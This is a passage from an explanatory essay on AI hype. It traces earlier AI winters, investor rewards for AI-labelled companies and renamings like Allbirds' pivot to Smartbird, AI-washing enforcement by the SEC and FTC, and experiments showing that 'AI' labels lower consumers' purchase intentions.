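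Present commitments are much larger. Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, the cost of financing it, and a 12% return. It warned that over $3.5 trillion of this infrastructure could be at risk of impairment, meaning that the owners might have to report that it is worth less than they paid. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre has to repay the loan even if chatbots disappoint their users, which gives it a strong reason to keep making promises, much as Moravec's colleagues did.

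### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate Russian into English in front of reporters. Press coverage was enthusiastic, and one headline announced a "robot brain". The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had chosen the 49 sentences it translated in advance. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might be translating in important fields within five years, or perhaps three. The US government badly wanted to read Soviet scientific papers, so it paid for a decade of research on machine translation.

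Words with several meanings turned out to be the main difficulty in machine translation. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field, gave a famous example in 1960. A boy is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this "pen" is a child's enclosure, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A program with a dictionary and some grammar has no information about the sizes of things, and Bar-Hillel saw no practical way to supply all the knowledge of this kind that it would need.

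In 1964 the National Research Council set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the lack of progress in machine translation. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anything useful. It also found that the government had no shortage of human translators, so the agencies had little need for even a decent machine. They had spent about $20 million on the research, and most of them stopped funding it. Little serious research continued in the United States for more than a decade, and many people lost their careers.

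The failure of machine translation did little damage to the rest of AI. The agencies abandoned translation, but DARPA kept giving AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions until the early 1970s. The translation projects mostly went by their own name and belonged as much to linguistics as to AI, which may have protected the rest of the field. This is only one case, and different officials controlled the different budgets, so the name may not have mattered. But the outcome is consistent with the brand argument, that a failure mainly hurts work that shares its label.

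The people who bought machine translation were also the ones who judged it. The public didn't use the translations, so it had no reason to feel let down. The most famous blunder of the period is almost certainly an invention. In the story, a computer translates "the spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back and produces "the vodka is good but the meat is rotten". People seem to have treated machine translation more as a joke than as a grievance.

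### The Lighthill report

British AI researchers hoped to find general problem-solving methods that would work for robots, language and games. In a review for the Science Research Council, published in 1973, James Lighthill judged that no part of the field had yet had "the major impact that was then promised".

Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". Many AI programs of the time solved a problem by searching through possible sequences of actions. If a robot can do any of ten things at each step, a six-step plan has 10⁶ possible versions, and a computer that checks a million a second finishes in one second. A twelve-step plan has 10¹² versions and takes about twelve days, while an eighteen-step plan takes roughly 32,000 years. A program can therefore look impressive in a demonstration with a few toy blocks and be useless in a factory. John McCarthy answered,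 correctly, that AI researchers had known about this from the beginning. Much of their work consisted of looking for ways to avoid searching everything, but they had not solved the problem.

After the report the council withdrew most of its support, and AI research in Britain continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding didn't return until 1983, when the government started the £350 million Alvey programme of computing research, largely because it was worried about Japan.

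The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. He found that the main American society for AI, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, so membership almost tripled during the years usually described as the field's darkest. Joining cost little, so membership reflects interest rather than funding, and the cuts to the largest laboratories were real. But the figures show that a few important funders can turn against a technology while enthusiasm for it spreads elsewhere.

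### Expert systems and the panel that predicted a winter

AI came back in the 1980s as a business. An expert system is a program that applies a large collection of "if–then" rules taken from human specialists. The best-known early one, XCON, checked orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. A simplified rule might add a cable to any order that included a disk drive but no cable to fit it. XCON had thousands of such rules and saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 corporations were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on in-house departments. Many of those departments bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy had invented and most American AI researchers used.

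Governments also invested in AI. In 1981 Japan set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build machines that could hold conversations and interpret pictures. The US responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had spent $100 million on 92 projects by 1985.

In 1984, during this boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Austin, Texas, on whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published discussion. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, opened by describing a worst case in which, within five years, the military's autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would give up and every start-up would collapse. A "big backlash" would follow in which "you can't get money for anything connected with AI", and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott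 said some people called this the "AI winter", a phrase that recalled the "nuclear winter" then in the news, but he didn't think it was likely.

In his history of AI, Daniel Crevier describes the prediction as a chain reaction that Roger Schank, also of Yale, and others foresaw. Pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would end. In his opening remarks, however, Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. Companies such as Exxon and Xerox were setting up AI groups, and because there weren't enough trained people, they filled them with staff who had read a book on the subject. He feared that these groups would produce less than their employers hoped, and that the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense that they had spent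 millions and got nothing. The government would then stop paying for research, including research that might have worked.

This is a theory of spillover among company presidents rather than consumers. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University also complained that people had diluted the term "AI" until it meant expert systems, then rules, then anything written in Lisp. He expected the field to be blamed for the failures of people who had never been good at AI. Schank gave an example of the confusion. When he told a colleague that his new company's educational software contained no AI, the colleague replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?"

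John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built XCON, made the best case against all this. He did not see why people with mistaken expectations would walk away. Someone who hoped for a marvel and got a useful tool would be somewhat disappointed but still better off than before, and would probably just become better informed. As long as some projects succeeded, managers would think they might be luckier next time. McDermott had an obvious interest in believing this, and when an audience member asked for other successful systems, he could name several but couldn't say how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought government funding would continue or even grow.

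The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within a year, and most of the specialist companies had failed by the early 1990s. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Expert systems were expensive to update and made ridiculous mistakes outside their speciality. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat's favourite example was a skin-disease program that would diagnose measles from a description of a rusty old car.

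Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario largely came true, but only partly for the reasons the panel had discussed. Lisp machines failed mainly because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become powerful enough to run the same programs for less money, so even customers who were happy with AI had reason to stop buying them. Schwartz's cuts look more like punishment for failed promises, but he was an expert making his own judgement, and pressure from Schank's angry company presidents isn't needed to explain them. One project that survived, a planning system for military transport, saved so much during the 1991 Gulf War that, by DARPA's estimate, it repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

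### Public attitudes at the time

Ordinary people hardly appear in these accounts. They may have read about expert systems, but few ever used one. Opinion polls on AI from the period are scarce, so the best long record comes from newspapers.

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI on a five-point scale, and marked any hopes or fears from a list that appeared in it.

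The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI fell from 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995. The complaint that AI was making too little progress was most common in 1988, when one article described an industry in "retrenchment" after failing to build machines that could recognise objects or reason like a person. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years, and the winter didn't reverse that balance.

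Fast and Horvitz's results may overstate how optimistic readers were, because journalists often get their stories from researchers and companies, who tend to be optimistic. The workers who labelled the paragraphs agreed on whether one was optimistic or pessimistic only 70% of the time, and they judged articles from the 1980s with the attitudes of 2016. The study counted a fear if just one of three workers saw it. When Fast and Horvitz checked the labels for military uses of AI, about a fifth were wrong. They tested one trend, the growing fear of losing control of AI, against Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise, but no such check exists for the 1980s.

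For the years before 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of New York Times articles. Only 40 of these mentioned AI, and the first dates from 1977, after the ALPAC report of 1966 and the Lighthill report of 1973. As far as the summaries show, the newspaper barely used the term when funders withdrew following those reports, and a public that seldom saw the term can't have turned against it. Robots were more familiar, appearing in 247 summaries, many about missiles and space.

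Some members of the public did have strong feelings about computers, though. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science magazine, came to the 1984 panel from a seminar that the writer Isaac Asimov had organised for people from all walks of life. Most of them made no distinction between computers and AI. They were enthusiastic, especially about education, but Waldrop was more struck by their fears of surveillance, of losing their jobs to machines, and of becoming a cog in a system that they couldn't control. He told the researchers that these fears were as strong as the inflated hopes and not groundless, and that they should "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". The attendees weren't a representative sample of the country, but they had fears that sound very familiar now, before they had any AI products to be disappointed with.

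### Comparing the winters with today

Some parts of the old pattern have returned. Companies use a vague label for many different things, staff learn the subject in a hurry, and most corporate buyers say the results fall short of their goals. Schank would probably recognise a company that starts an AI project because its competitors have one, and Gartner's forecast of cancelled agent projects resembles his prediction for the AI groups of 1984.

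So far, funders have not withdrawn as they did in earlier AI winters. In the 1960s and 1970s, a single committee or agency could cause a winter by cutting funding. Today the money comes from large technology companies, their lenders and shareholders, governments and millions of customers, who are unlikely to all withdraw at once. Brandt reported in the National CIO Review that Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, 47% more than the year before. A crash is still possible, since spending also grew quickly before 1987, and investors could lose the large sums they have put in.

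AI has also become more versatile. XCON could only configure computers, while a single language model can write code, answer questions and summarise documents. If an expert system failed, its owner was left with only a set of rules. A company that cancels a badly planned chatbot project today can try again with a better model a few months later, which makes John McDermott's patient customer more plausible now than in 1984.

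The biggest difference between the AI winters and today is who is unhappy. In the 1980s, funders and corporate customers were disappointed, while the public mostly lost interest. Now millions of people use AI products, encounter them at work and school, and have strong opinions about them. Funding collapsed after 1987 without hostile newspaper coverage, whereas hostility has grown since 2023 even as funding has soared. The winters are therefore a poor guide to the public's reaction, but a reasonable guide to what disappointed investors might do.

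## How investors reward the AI label

Disappointed investors could end the AI boom, but for now many of them pay more for companies that adopt the AI label, even though shoppers dislike it. Someone buying a kettle wants to know how well it boils water, while someone buying shares in the kettle maker wants to know what other investors will pay for them later. An investor can therefore think AI kettles are ridiculous and still buy the shares. According to a 2024 Goldman Sachs report quoted by Widder and Hicks, investors might still make money even if AI doesn't deliver on its promise, because "bubbles take a long time to burst".

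Investors often value a company at a multiple of its yearly earnings. Suppose the kettle maker earns $10 million a year and investors value it at ten times that, or $100 million. It prints "AI" on its kettles, some shoppers go elsewhere, and earnings fall by 5% to $9.5 million. If the fashion for AI leads investors to pay fourteen times earnings, the company is worth $133 million, a third more than before, even though it sells fewer kettles.

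If the fashion passes and the multiple returns to ten, the company is worth $95 million, slightly less than at the start. But by then the managers may have sold some of their shares, or the company may have raised cash by issuing new ones at the high price. So using the label for a year can be worthwhile even if it harms the business in the long run.

Investors can have good reason to respond to a company's new name, because the name may come with a new business. CoreWeave started in 2017 as a miner of the cryptocurrency Ethereum (Invezz, *US firms pivot to AI as markets reward hype but punish missteps*, 2026). It gave up mining, became a supplier of cloud computing for AI, and listed on the Nasdaq in 2025, so valuing it as a crypto miner after that would have been a mistake.

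### Measuring what a name is worth

Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement with an event study. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a rise after a company changes its name may have nothing to do with the name. An event study estimates how the price would have moved without the announcement and subtracts that from the actual change.

The researcher first takes a period before the announcement, perhaps 200 trading days, and works out how the share usually moves with the market. This gives two numbers. Beta (β) is how much the share tends to rise when the market rises by 1%, and alpha (α) is its average daily drift when the market doesn't move. Then, for each day around the announcement:

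abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Say a company has an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.2, and it adds "AI" to its name on a day when the market rises by 1%. Its shares should rise by about 0.05% + 1.2 × 1% = 1.25%. If they rise by 9%, the abnormal return is 9% − 1.25% = 7.75%. Researchers usually include a few days on either side, in case the news leaked early or investors later changed their minds.

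| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | −0.5% | −0.55% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Announcement | 1.0% | 1.25% | 9.0% | 7.75% |
| Day after | 0.5% | 0.65% | −2.0% | −2.65% |

The abnormal returns add up to a cumulative abnormal return of 6.15%. For one company this could easily be luck. If its abnormal return typically varies by 3 percentage points a day, it varies by about 3 × √3 = 5.2 points over three days. But if 95 companies averaged 6.15%, the luck would mostly cancel out, and the average would vary by only about 5.2 ÷ √95 = 0.5 points. A 6.15% average would be far outside that range.

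This last step assumes that the 95 cases are independent, but companies that adopt a fashionable name in the same few months are not. If their whole sector is rising faster than the market, the formula will also count some of that rise as an effect of the name. And an event study measures the reaction to everything the company announced that day, so it can't separate the effect of a new name from that of a new chief executive or new funding.

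### Adding and dropping ".com"

The best-known study of this kind, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), examined 95 companies that changed to internet-related ".com" names between mid-1998 and mid-1999, during the internet boom. Their cumulative abnormal return was about 74% over the ten days around the announcement.

The effect was strikingly large, but more importantly, it was similar regardless of how much the company had to do with the internet. If investors had been responding to real news about the business, a firm that already sold things online should have gained a different amount than one that had barely started. A company with no internet business may have been announcing a plan to start one, but a plan is worth much less than a working business, and investors seem to have paid about the same for both.

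Cooper and colleagues also found no sign that the gains faded afterwards, and called the increase permanent. But the companies had changed their names before the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, and the gains lasted only as long as the boom.

Some of the same researchers later studied the crash. Rau reports in *Name Changes*, a page about this work, that after mid-2000 companies stopped adding ".com" and hurried to remove it, and that those that removed it had cumulative abnormal returns of about 64% over sixty days. Sixty days is long enough for other news to affect returns, and companies that survived long enough to rename themselves were probably among the healthier ones. Even so, investors appear to have rewarded companies for adding the name and then, within a couple of years, for removing it, which roughly fits the brand argument about how people treat a label that has gone bad.

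Rau and two colleagues found something similar among mutual funds, which pool small investors' money. Funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style, or to drop an unfashionable one, took in about 30% more money than expected over the following year, but their performance didn't improve. This evidence is in some ways cleaner than the dot-com result because a fund's returns are easy to check.

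### AI names and AI talk

C3.ai, a business software company, has renamed itself as technology fashions changed. It began as C3 Energy, became C3 IoT when the "internet of things" was popular, and took its present name in 2019. Its stock symbol is "AI".

There is less evidence on AI names in general than on dot-com names. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt*, a compilation from other sources, counts roughly 27 to 33 US-listed companies that have rebranded around AI since 2023. It also mentions a 2019 study of only ten companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names, whose abnormal returns stayed positive for two months. The compilation's figures for single companies cover periods of different lengths, so averaging them would mean little.

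According to GMT8 Press, an analysis of 870 companies that had changed their names since 2017 found that share prices fell by a median of 2% within a month and an average of 18% after a year. This is weak evidence about AI, because the analysis covers name changes of every kind. Companies in trouble are also more likely to want a new name, so their shares might have fallen anyway.

The evidence is better on companies that talk about AI without changing their names. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Li of listed American companies. Li compared how much companies talked about AI with how much they did about it, judged partly by the AI specialists they employed. Shares in the companies that talked most gained more than expected around earnings announcements. Over the next 180 trading days, only the companies that had invested in AI did better than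 expected. Once Li allowed for fixed differences between companies, a company's past talk about AI barely predicted whether it would later hire people to work on it.

Wen and Guo tested the same idea on Chinese companies from 2018 to mid-2025. To measure talk, they multiplied the count of AI keywords in financial reports by an exaggeration score that an AI model gave the companies' investor slides. To measure action, they combined the quality of a company's patents, the share of its intangible assets that came from AI, and what it paid its key technical staff. Talk again did not predict action, and the gap between them was wider among companies that had trouble raising money. Companies with high exaggeration scores had positive abnormal returns for three to six months after their disclosures and negative ones from six to twelve months.

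The most interesting finding is about who wasn't fooled. Social security funds and the larger mutual funds, which tend to hold shares for years, often visited companies in person, and they reduced their holdings where talk had run ahead of investment. Analysts' downgrades and sales by small investors followed. So "investors" are more than one audience too, and those who pay extra for the label may be mostly the ones who never visit the factory. (An AI model's opinion of a slide is a questionable measure of exaggeration, though, and a company that is really investing heavily in AI has every reason to mention it often.)

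*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) also suggests that the market as a whole doesn't simply reward companies for talking about AI. It ranks shares by how strongly their prices have tended to move with the amount of AI that people use. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the most exposed shares returned about 0.6 percentage points a week more than the least exposed. How often companies' filings used phrases such as "machine learning" and "LLM" explained almost none of this difference. Talking about AI may still raise returns, but it can't account for the gains of companies that benefit from AI being used. The data also cover little more than two years, all of them good for AI shares.

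These studies support a modest version of the second link. When a company talks about AI, its share price seems to rise for some months, mainly because of less careful investors. Much of the large, lasting gain has gone to companies with a real connection to the technology.

### From Allbirds to Smartbird

Allbirds, a maker of wool trainers popular with technology investors, was worth about $4 billion when it went public in 2021. By early 2026 it had closed all its full-price shops in the United States. On April 1 it agreed to sell the shoe business to a brand management company for $39 million, about 1% of its peak value (Fortune, 2026). The sale left the company with little more than its stock-market listing.

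Two weeks later it announced that it would become a provider of computing power for AI, under the name NewBird AI. Wahba (2026) noted in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that the company had "no history whatsoever there". Its shares rose 582% in a day.

The amounts involved were small by the standards of the AI boom. Allbirds had about 8.8 million shares, and the price peaked at nearly $20, which valued the company at around $175 million. Before the announcement the shares must have cost less than $3, which made the company worth perhaps $25 million. Investors therefore valued it at up to $150 million more after it announced a plan. Ordinary market movements can't explain any noticeable part of a 582% rise, so nearly all of it counts as abnormal. But Allbirds had announced a new business as well as a new name, and speculators may also have bought because the price was rising.

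Most of the gain disappeared within weeks. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company changed its name again on June 17, to Smartbird, and that its shares rose by more than 50% in the morning before falling back. It had no data centres and no customers. That day it also announced that it had doubled its financing to $100 million and hired Nadia Carlsten, who had run Denmark's national AI supercomputer centre, so the jump can't be attributed to the new name alone. Carlsten predicted that "in a few months, people won't even remember the shoes". *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes this remark alongside the story of an iced tea company whose shares rose by almost 400% after it added "Blockchain" to its name during the cryptocurrency craze.

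Smartbird's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shows that the company took in $2.8 million from its new business in the three months to June 30 and spent the same amount on providing the service, before paying for staff and offices. Its operating loss was $10.7 million. Investors had provided only $8.25 million of the $100 million in financing and could choose whether to provide the rest. In the filing, Smartbird calls the business "highly speculative" and warns that enthusiasm for AI may be "disconnected from our ability to benefit from it".

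The filing also shows how a label can bring in money. During the same quarter the company sold about 2.6 million new shares to the public for $15.4 million, or roughly $6 a share, about twice the price before the pivot. In November it announced partnerships with several technology companies, including the server maker Supermicro, but the share price didn't recover. *Smartbird AI pivot in trouble amid Supermicro China chip scandal* (Toon, 2026) reports that the shares reached their high for the week, $1.23, on December 2. At that price, anyone who had bought at $6 had lost about 80%. Nasdaq can remove a company whose shares stay below $1.

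A similar name change hasn't helped The Arena Group, which published Sports Illustrated articles credited to authors who didn't exist. It is now Paradium.AI, and in November it announced heavy third-quarter losses amid what it called an "all in" move to AI, according to *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Reporters prefer ridiculous pivots to duller successes like CoreWeave's change of business, so cases like these probably make renaming look worse than it is.

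### AI washing

Smartbird told investors in writing that its business was unproven. AI washing, by contrast, means falsely claiming that a product or company uses AI, or exaggerating how much it does. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly something is.

In a widely cited 2019 study, MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, examined 2,830 European companies classified as AI start-ups and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI mattered to what they sold. The companies hadn't always described themselves as AI start-ups, and some had been given the label by websites that sort start-ups into categories, though headlines treated the finding as mass deception. MMC also found that AI start-ups attracted between 15% and 50% more money in a funding round than other technology companies, so most mislabelled companies had little reason to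 correct the mistake.

The 40% figure is out of date. In 2019 a start-up needed specialists and data to use machine learning, but today it can rent a language model and connect it to its product in an afternoon. Almost any company can now truthfully say it uses AI, so newer studies such as Li's measure how much a company invests in it.

In the United States, the SEC pursues companies that mislead investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues those that mislead customers.

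In March 2024 the SEC announced its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia had said it used machine learning to analyse its clients' data, such as spending and social media activity, and predict which companies would do well. The SEC found Delphia had never done this. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

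These are small sums. If the AI label brought a start-up even 15% more in a $10 million funding round, the extra $1.5 million would be more than six times Delphia's penalty. MMC's figures don't show that the label caused the premium, since AI start-ups may also have been better companies. At first, penalties were both small and unlikely, so companies had little reason to fear them.

Later cases were more serious. In June 2024 the SEC charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. Joonko said it used AI to find job candidates from under-represented groups, but most of the alleged lies were about its customers and revenue rather than its AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its software for taking drive-through orders, which needed human help with the great majority of orders. In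 April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app called Nate. Saniger told investors that AI completed the app's purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its documents were as good as a human lawyer's, and it agreed to pay $193,000. Three of the other companies sold schemes for making money from online shops, which they said AI would help run. Customers lost millions of dollars, but the same offers have been sold for decades under other buzzwords.

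The fifth company, Rytr, differs from the others because its tool did what it advertised. The software wrote product reviews full of details that the user had never supplied, and the FTC objected that people could post them as genuine. Two of the five commissioners voted against bringing the case, and in December 2025 the FTC, by then under different leadership, set aside its order against the company. The FTC still pursued false claims that year. It acted against Workado, which claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text when the FTC put the figure at 53% for general writing. It also sued Air AI, which claimed that its software could replace human sales staff.

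Builder.ai, based in London, is the largest failure that people often describe as AI washing. It promised that customers could order an app almost as easily as a pizza, with help from an AI assistant called Natasha. It raised more than $450 million from investors, including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did much of the work that the company credited to AI. Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. The immediate cause was inflated sales figures. The company had told investors that its 2024 sales were about $220 million, but the true figure was closer to $50 million.

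Soon afterwards a story spread online that Builder.ai's AI was really 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, spoke to former employees and concluded that this was false. The company employed many human developers, but it had also built a working tool that generated code with language models. People still remember Builder.ai for that story, although exaggerated sales would have sunk a company that didn't sell AI just as quickly. They blamed AI for what was mostly an accounting problem, which is some evidence that the AI label affects what people blame when a business fails.

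### Whether high valuations sour opinion

Investors' enthusiasm could cause hostility even without bad products. People may resent the size of the fortunes or suspect, as Diehl does, that financial engineering is driving the AI boom.

William Quinn, who teaches finance at Queen's University Belfast and co-wrote a history of financial bubbles, told the New York Times, "I can't really remember a boom with such active hostility to it". The article also appeared in The Star as *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. Quinn said people had fears about electricity, bicycles and cars, but they also had hopes. This is one historian's judgement, and there are no polls from early booms, such as the one in railway shares in the 1840s, to check it against.

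Polls from the dot-com years support Quinn. In 1999, near the height of the bubble, about seven in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that the internet had been a change for the better. Valuations were absurd, companies stuck the fashionable label on everything, and plenty of online shops never made a profit. Many people lost money when the bubble burst, but they mostly went on liking the internet and using it more, which suggests that inflated share prices alone aren't enough to make people hate a technology.

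One difference may be that people could join earlier booms. The Star suggests that the gold rush and the dot-com boom offered at least the illusion that anyone could take part, whereas starting an AI company takes expertise and a great deal of money. Ordinary investors could also buy shares in young internet companies, often far too early, while Anthropic reached its $965 billion valuation without selling shares to the public. This can't be the whole explanation, because many people who dislike AI are making money from it. Roughly six in ten American adults own shares, often through pension funds that hold Nvidia and Microsoft.

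Surveys offer only indirect evidence on whether AI companies' valuations affect public opinion. In Edelman's trust survey, published in January 2026, two-thirds of low-income Americans and nearly half of high-income ones expected people like them to be left behind by generative AI rather than gain from it. In a 2024 survey of voters in the San Francisco Bay Area, three-quarters said the leading technology companies had too much power and influence. These answers show worry about who benefits and who is in charge, which people could feel even if AI companies were worth much less. In a Bank of America survey in October 2025, 54% of fund managers said AI shares were in a bubble, but that survey covered investors rather than the general public.

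The claim that valuations themselves turn people against AI therefore rests on commentary. In *Tech CEOs Confused by Why Everybody Hates AI So Much*, Wilkins uses Quinn's remark to argue that the problem may be the technology rather than the public's attitude, but Quinn described the hostility without explaining it. Researchers could test the claim cheaply by describing the same AI company to two groups, telling only one that it was worth $965 billion, and asking both how they felt about AI.

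Valuations might also matter because of what they imply about jobs. If an AI company is expected to earn much of its money by doing work that people now do for wages, a high share price is partly a bet that AI will replace those workers. Investors already reason this way about software companies. In January 2026 an index of North American software shares fell by 15%, its worst month in 17 years, because investors feared that AI would replace the software. Workers who see this news and worry about their own jobs have a very similar fear to the one those investors acted on.

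## How buyers respond to the AI label

A company that adopts the AI label to please investors still has to sell its products to ordinary people. Share prices are public, but nobody publishes how many sales a company loses because of the label, so researchers usually ask people what they would buy. Their main measure is purchase intention, which is how likely people say they are to buy something, rather than actual sales.

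An AI label can describe either a product or its advertising. "AI-powered" on a television means that the product contains AI, while "AI-generated" under a photo of a burger means only that a computer made the picture. A shopper might avoid the television because they don't trust the technology inside it, and the burger because they think the restaurant couldn't be bothered to photograph its food. Headlines about consumers rejecting AI often mix these up.

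### Products that contain AI

The best-known experiments on products are by Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2025), in *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology*. The paper first appeared in June 2024 and soon made the news, because companies were then adding AI to so many products. It reports six experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, described in Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?*, everybody read about the same television, but one group's description called it "AI-powered" and the other's mentioned "new technology". The "AI-powered" group was less likely to want it. The same thing happened with refrigerators, cars, vacuum cleaners and health services, and Rogelberg (2024), in *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?*, quotes Gursoy as saying that purchase intention fell "in every single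 case". Rogelberg reports about 200 participants, which is probably the size of a single experiment.

The choice of comparison makes the result harder to interpret. Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* describes the television experiment as a test of including the words "artificial intelligence" or leaving them out. According to news coverage, though, the other television was described as "high tech" or as having "new technology", both flattering phrases. (Langer and colleagues had the same problem with "sophisticated statistical model".) The results would look the same if "AI-powered" put people off or if it had no effect and "high tech" made the other television more attractive. The experiments therefore show fairly clearly that "AI" sells worse than other flattering terms, but less clearly that it sells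 worse than no such term.

Cicek and colleagues think the label works through emotional trust, a gut feeling of security about a product, which differs from a reasoned judgement that the product works. Tulfo, in *Brands should avoid this popular term. It's turning off customers*, reports Gursoy's view that people who don't understand AI fall back on this feeling, and that films about villainous robots shaped it long before ChatGPT. To test the idea, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which splits the label's effect into a part that passes through trust and a part that doesn't:

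effect of label on purchase intention = (effect of label on trust × effect of trust on purchase intention) + remaining effect of label

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the label lowers trust by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and that each point of trust is associated with 0.6 points of purchase intention. The drop through trust is then −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 points. If purchase intention fell by 0.4 points overall, trust would account for three-quarters of the fall. This method's weakness is that researchers can randomly assign the label but not trust. Someone who doesn't need a new television may rate it low on everything, which alone would make trust and purchase intention move together.

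The fall was larger for products people consider risky to buy, such as cars and tools for diagnosing illness, than for vacuum cleaners. Perceived risk is a sensible explanation, since a wrong diagnosis can kill. But the term "AI" also changes people's idea of some products more than others. A "high-tech" car might have heated seats and a large screen, whereas readers may assume that an "AI-powered" car drives itself. Some of the fall for cars could therefore be a reasonable reaction to self-driving rather than dislike of the term.

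Gursoy and other colleagues later studied hotels and restaurants. Hollenbeck reports in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust* that customers trusted a service less when they learned that it involved AI, but only where they expected human warmth, as with dining recommendations. Disclosure made little difference for check-ins. The researchers attributed most of the discomfort to fears that AI might one day surpass human intelligence and that it threatens what makes people unique. Gursoy says that computers and the internet never provoked such fears, but this is an overstatement, given how people at Isaac Asimov's 1984 seminar felt about computers.

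Like the readers in Langer and colleagues' experiment, none of these participants had used the product they were rating. Some may have had bad experiences with other AI products, but the explanations the researchers favour (risk, and a threat to people's place in the world) can apply even to people whom AI has never disappointed.

### Pictures and advertisements made by AI

Researchers who study AI-generated pictures of things like soup mostly point to effort and authenticity to explain why people would object to them. Risk doesn't explain it, because a picture of soup can't cause a crash or a misdiagnosis.

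*AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and colleagues, published in the *British Food Journal*. People who saw a label identifying an image as AI-generated thought it was less authentic and had taken less effort to make. They also expected the food to taste worse and were less inclined to buy it. The effect was stronger when the food cost more than usual.

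Customers have some reason to judge soup by its photograph. They can't taste the food in advance, so they look for signs that the seller cares. Hiring a photographer costs money, and a restaurant that expected to disappoint its customers would have less reason to pay for one. An AI image costs almost nothing, so customers can learn very little about the restaurant from it. A photograph is also some evidence that the dish exists. If customers reason this way, the AI label should do the most harm to sellers who charge extra for care, and advertising research supports this. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* summarises eight studies by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice, published in June 2026, in which people took AI disclosure in an ad as a sign of low effort and assumed that the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when an ad emphasised efficient machines.

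Patil and Rice, who used some data from Meta, also found that disclosure lowered click-through rates (the share of people who click on an ad after seeing it) by 2.23 percentage points. The ads must have been unusually popular to begin with, because click-through rates are below 1% on many advertising platforms. The same drop couldn't occur on an ordinary website.

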